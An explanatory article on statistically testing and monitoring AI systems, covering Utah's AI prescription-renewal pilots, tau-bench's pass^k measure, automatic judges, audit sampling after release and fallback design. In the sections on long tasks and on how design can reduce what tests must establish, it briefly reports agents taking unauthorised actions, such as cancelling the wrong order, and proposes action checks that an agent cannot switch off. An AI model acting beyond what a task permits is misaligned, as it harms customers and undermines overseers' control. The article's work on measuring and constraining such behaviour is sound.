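In another pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These targets are stricter, but a system whose true agreement rate is below them can still pass by chance. A system with a true rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. Legion can pass the second stage with up to 9 disagreements, but showing with 95%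 confidence that the true rate is above 99% would require 4 or fewer.

### Repeated runs and long tasks

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The benchmark tau-bench, in which AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts out of the n that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The overall score is the average across all tasks.

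Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to staff. A similarly named measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits work where software can pick out the correct attempt, such as a proof that a computer can check, but not work such as issuing refunds, where a shop can't make several attempts and keep only the best.

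Pan and colleagues also want testers to check that each run leaves the records correct and has no side effects. An agent that refunds the right order but cancels another has failed. Even without side effects, inconsistency can be unfair, as it would have been for the Belgian exam candidates whom Gemini passed in some runs and failed in others.

Repeating questions doesn't replace asking new ones. If a model usually gives the same answer each time, asking it 30 questions ten times each provides little more evidence than asking each question once. A perfect score on all 300 runs would then rule out only error rates above about 10%.

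Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it will succeed at a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time, or make one error in 5,000 steps.

Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities like this without evidence that the errors are independent. In a chain of steps, the result can be too pessimistic, because errors may cluster, as they do in cited answers, and the agent may correct some of its own mistakes. When one system checks another, the result can be too optimistic. If two systems each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, 1% get past both. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same requests, and close to 10% could get through.

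Testing whole tasks is safer than testing individual steps. If all 299 tasks in a test succeed, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, however the errors are spread over the steps. The test should count unauthorised actions as failures, because Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation between agents led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents finished more tasks.

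### What can make a good test result misleading

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the system will meet. Doctronic, an earlier Utah pilot, renews prescriptions. According to *Prescription Refills by AI?*, the company behind it reported that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is 4 disagreements, which rules out a disagreement rate above about 1.8% for urgent care. It is much weaker evidence about renewals, where the danger may be a side effect that has built up slowly over a year. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* mentions a JAMA Health Forum analysis that found limited evidence from before that pilot's launch.

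Testers should also include deliberately difficult cases, such as misspelled requests, contradictory documents or tools that stop responding, since a random sample may contain very few of them. They should count the results from these cases separately. If half the test cases are difficult ones, the overall error rate describes neither ordinary use nor the worst conditions.

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a particular group. If the software makes no errors on 3,000 patients, 60 of whom are pregnant, its error rate is below about 0.1% overall but could still be nearly 5% for pregnant patients. Doctronic's pilot deals with this by having doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A class with no errors in 250 renewals would have an error rate below about 1.2%.

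The clinicians' judgments used to grade an AI can also be wrong. According to State of Utah slides on Doctronic, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it also means that some disagreements are matters of opinion, and clinicians and the AI may sometimes agree because they made the same mistake. In the acne pilot, doctors review a prescription that the AI has already written, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. The test would be fairer if doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

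Automatic judges add their own errors. If a system's true error rate is e, and the judge catches a share s of errors but wrongly fails a share f of correct outputs, the error rate it reports is

e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the system is wrong 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs. The measured error rate will be about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the failed outputs will be correct. The tester can work backwards to the true error rate, but only if they know precisely the rate at which the judge fails correct outputs. If they believe that rate is 4% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate is about 2.2%, more than twice the true figure.

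A lenient judge is more dangerous than a strict one because it makes the system look more accurate than it is. If the judge catches only 60% of errors, a test that would otherwise need 299 clean cases needs about 500. People can correct much of this problem by rechecking every output the judge fails and a random sample of those it passes.

Test results can also become outdated when the system changes. Pan and colleagues say the organisation should record any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retest whatever it affects. If a shop changes its returns policy, it can retest only the questions about returns, but a new model could change any answer, so the shop would need to retest them all. If a supplier replaces its model every two months, and a clinic sees 100 suitable cases a month, the clinic will never collect 299 cases from one version. The clinic could instead run the old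 and new versions on the same past cases and have staff examine only the answers that differ, although this won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

### Monitoring after release

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor its performance. A hospital that uses one therefore can't leave all the monitoring to the supplier. Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect, but they cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

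Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions in a month. Customers complain about 50 answers, and 40 of those are wrong, which suggests an error rate of 0.4%. The company then checks 300 randomly chosen answers that nobody complained about and finds 6 wrong. That implies about 200 wrong answers among the other 9,950 (95% confidence interval roughly 70 to 430), so the complaints revealed perhaps one error in six.

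The same method works for missed alerts and for outputs that a reviewer has accepted. A hospital can pick patients at random from those without an alert and have a doctor examine their records. In the invented hospital where 10 of the 865 patients without an alert were infected, a doctor who checked 100 of them at random would find about one infected patient on average, and would find none 29% of the time. The hospital can also sample more of the patients just below the cut-off and fewer of the others, if it adjusts its estimate for the different sampling rates. For accepted outputs, a second reviewer should check the sample without knowing what the first one decided.

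A small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If Nolla's system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 are wrong, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of those 5. A doctor also reviews every case with an escalation or a side effect, but that helps only with errors that have already caused a visible problem.

The organisation should decide in advance what result would make it act. Suppose a company audits 300 chatbot answers a month and suspends the chatbot if 8 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, chance alone will lead to a suspension in about 1% of months. If the rate rises to 4%, the first month's audit will lead to a suspension about 91% of the time. Setting the limit below 8 wrong answers would detect the rise sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

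Incident counts also have to be divided by exposure, such as miles driven, before systems can be compared. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from self-driving car tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent. After the researchers allowed for this, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. These rates also leave out the times when a car did something dangerous and nobody took over.

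### When testing cannot be enough

Some decisions need far more reliability than any of these tests can show. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes "a massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the level that aviation achieves. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A large chatbot service might collect 3 billion answers fairly quickly, but nobody could check them all.

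Barrett and colleagues distinguish systems that engineers can fully check against measurements from existing systems that cannot be tested exhaustively, because their surroundings vary too much or the dangerous events are too rare. For the second group, engineers have to judge performance in untested conditions from similar systems, evidence about components and well-established theory. Most AI in hospitals and offices seems to belong to this group, and the theory behind it is weak. An engineer who has tested a steel beam under two loads can predict how it will behave under a load in between. Nobody can yet predict a language model's behavior this way, because it may answer two questions correctly and fail on a third that looks much the same.

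A system's design can reduce what tests have to establish. Because Nolla's system can't write open-ended prescriptions, its worst possible mistakes are choosing the wrong item from a short list and treating someone who should have seen a doctor. Tests therefore don't have to establish that it will never prescribe a dangerous dose of a heart drug. For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend a separate control that checks each action against what the task permits and that the agent can't switch off. They would keep irreversible actions subject to such controls until experience in the field shows that the controls work reliably.

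A fallback can also make very low failure rates easier to show. Suppose software at a chemical plant misses 1 dangerous rise in pressure in 1,000, and a relief valve fails to open 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10 million. Engineers could support that rate with about 3,000 error-free tests of the software and 30,000 of the valve, instead of 30 million of the two together. They would still have to justify treating the failures as independent. If the software and the valve rely on the same pressure sensor, the failures are not independent, because one broken sensor disables both.

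Fallbacks that rely on the AI to recognise danger need their own tests. Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Those patients may be a small share of the 1,250 whose cases doctors review in the first two stages, so high overall agreement with the doctors doesn't show that the handover works. Testers could use actors or simulated patients to create several hundred such cases, including some in which the patient mentions the symptoms or pregnancy only indirectly.

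Where there is little precedent, Barrett and colleagues suggest deploying gradually, so that people learn from each stage before deciding on the next. The rule of three gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. After n patients without a serious harm, the rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n patients should suffer no more than about 3 serious harms on average. Utah's pilot grows faster than this. After 100 patients without a serious harm, a rate at the 3/n limit would mean about 12 serious harms among the next 400. After 500, it would mean 6 among the next 1,000 patients, but 600 among the next 100,000.
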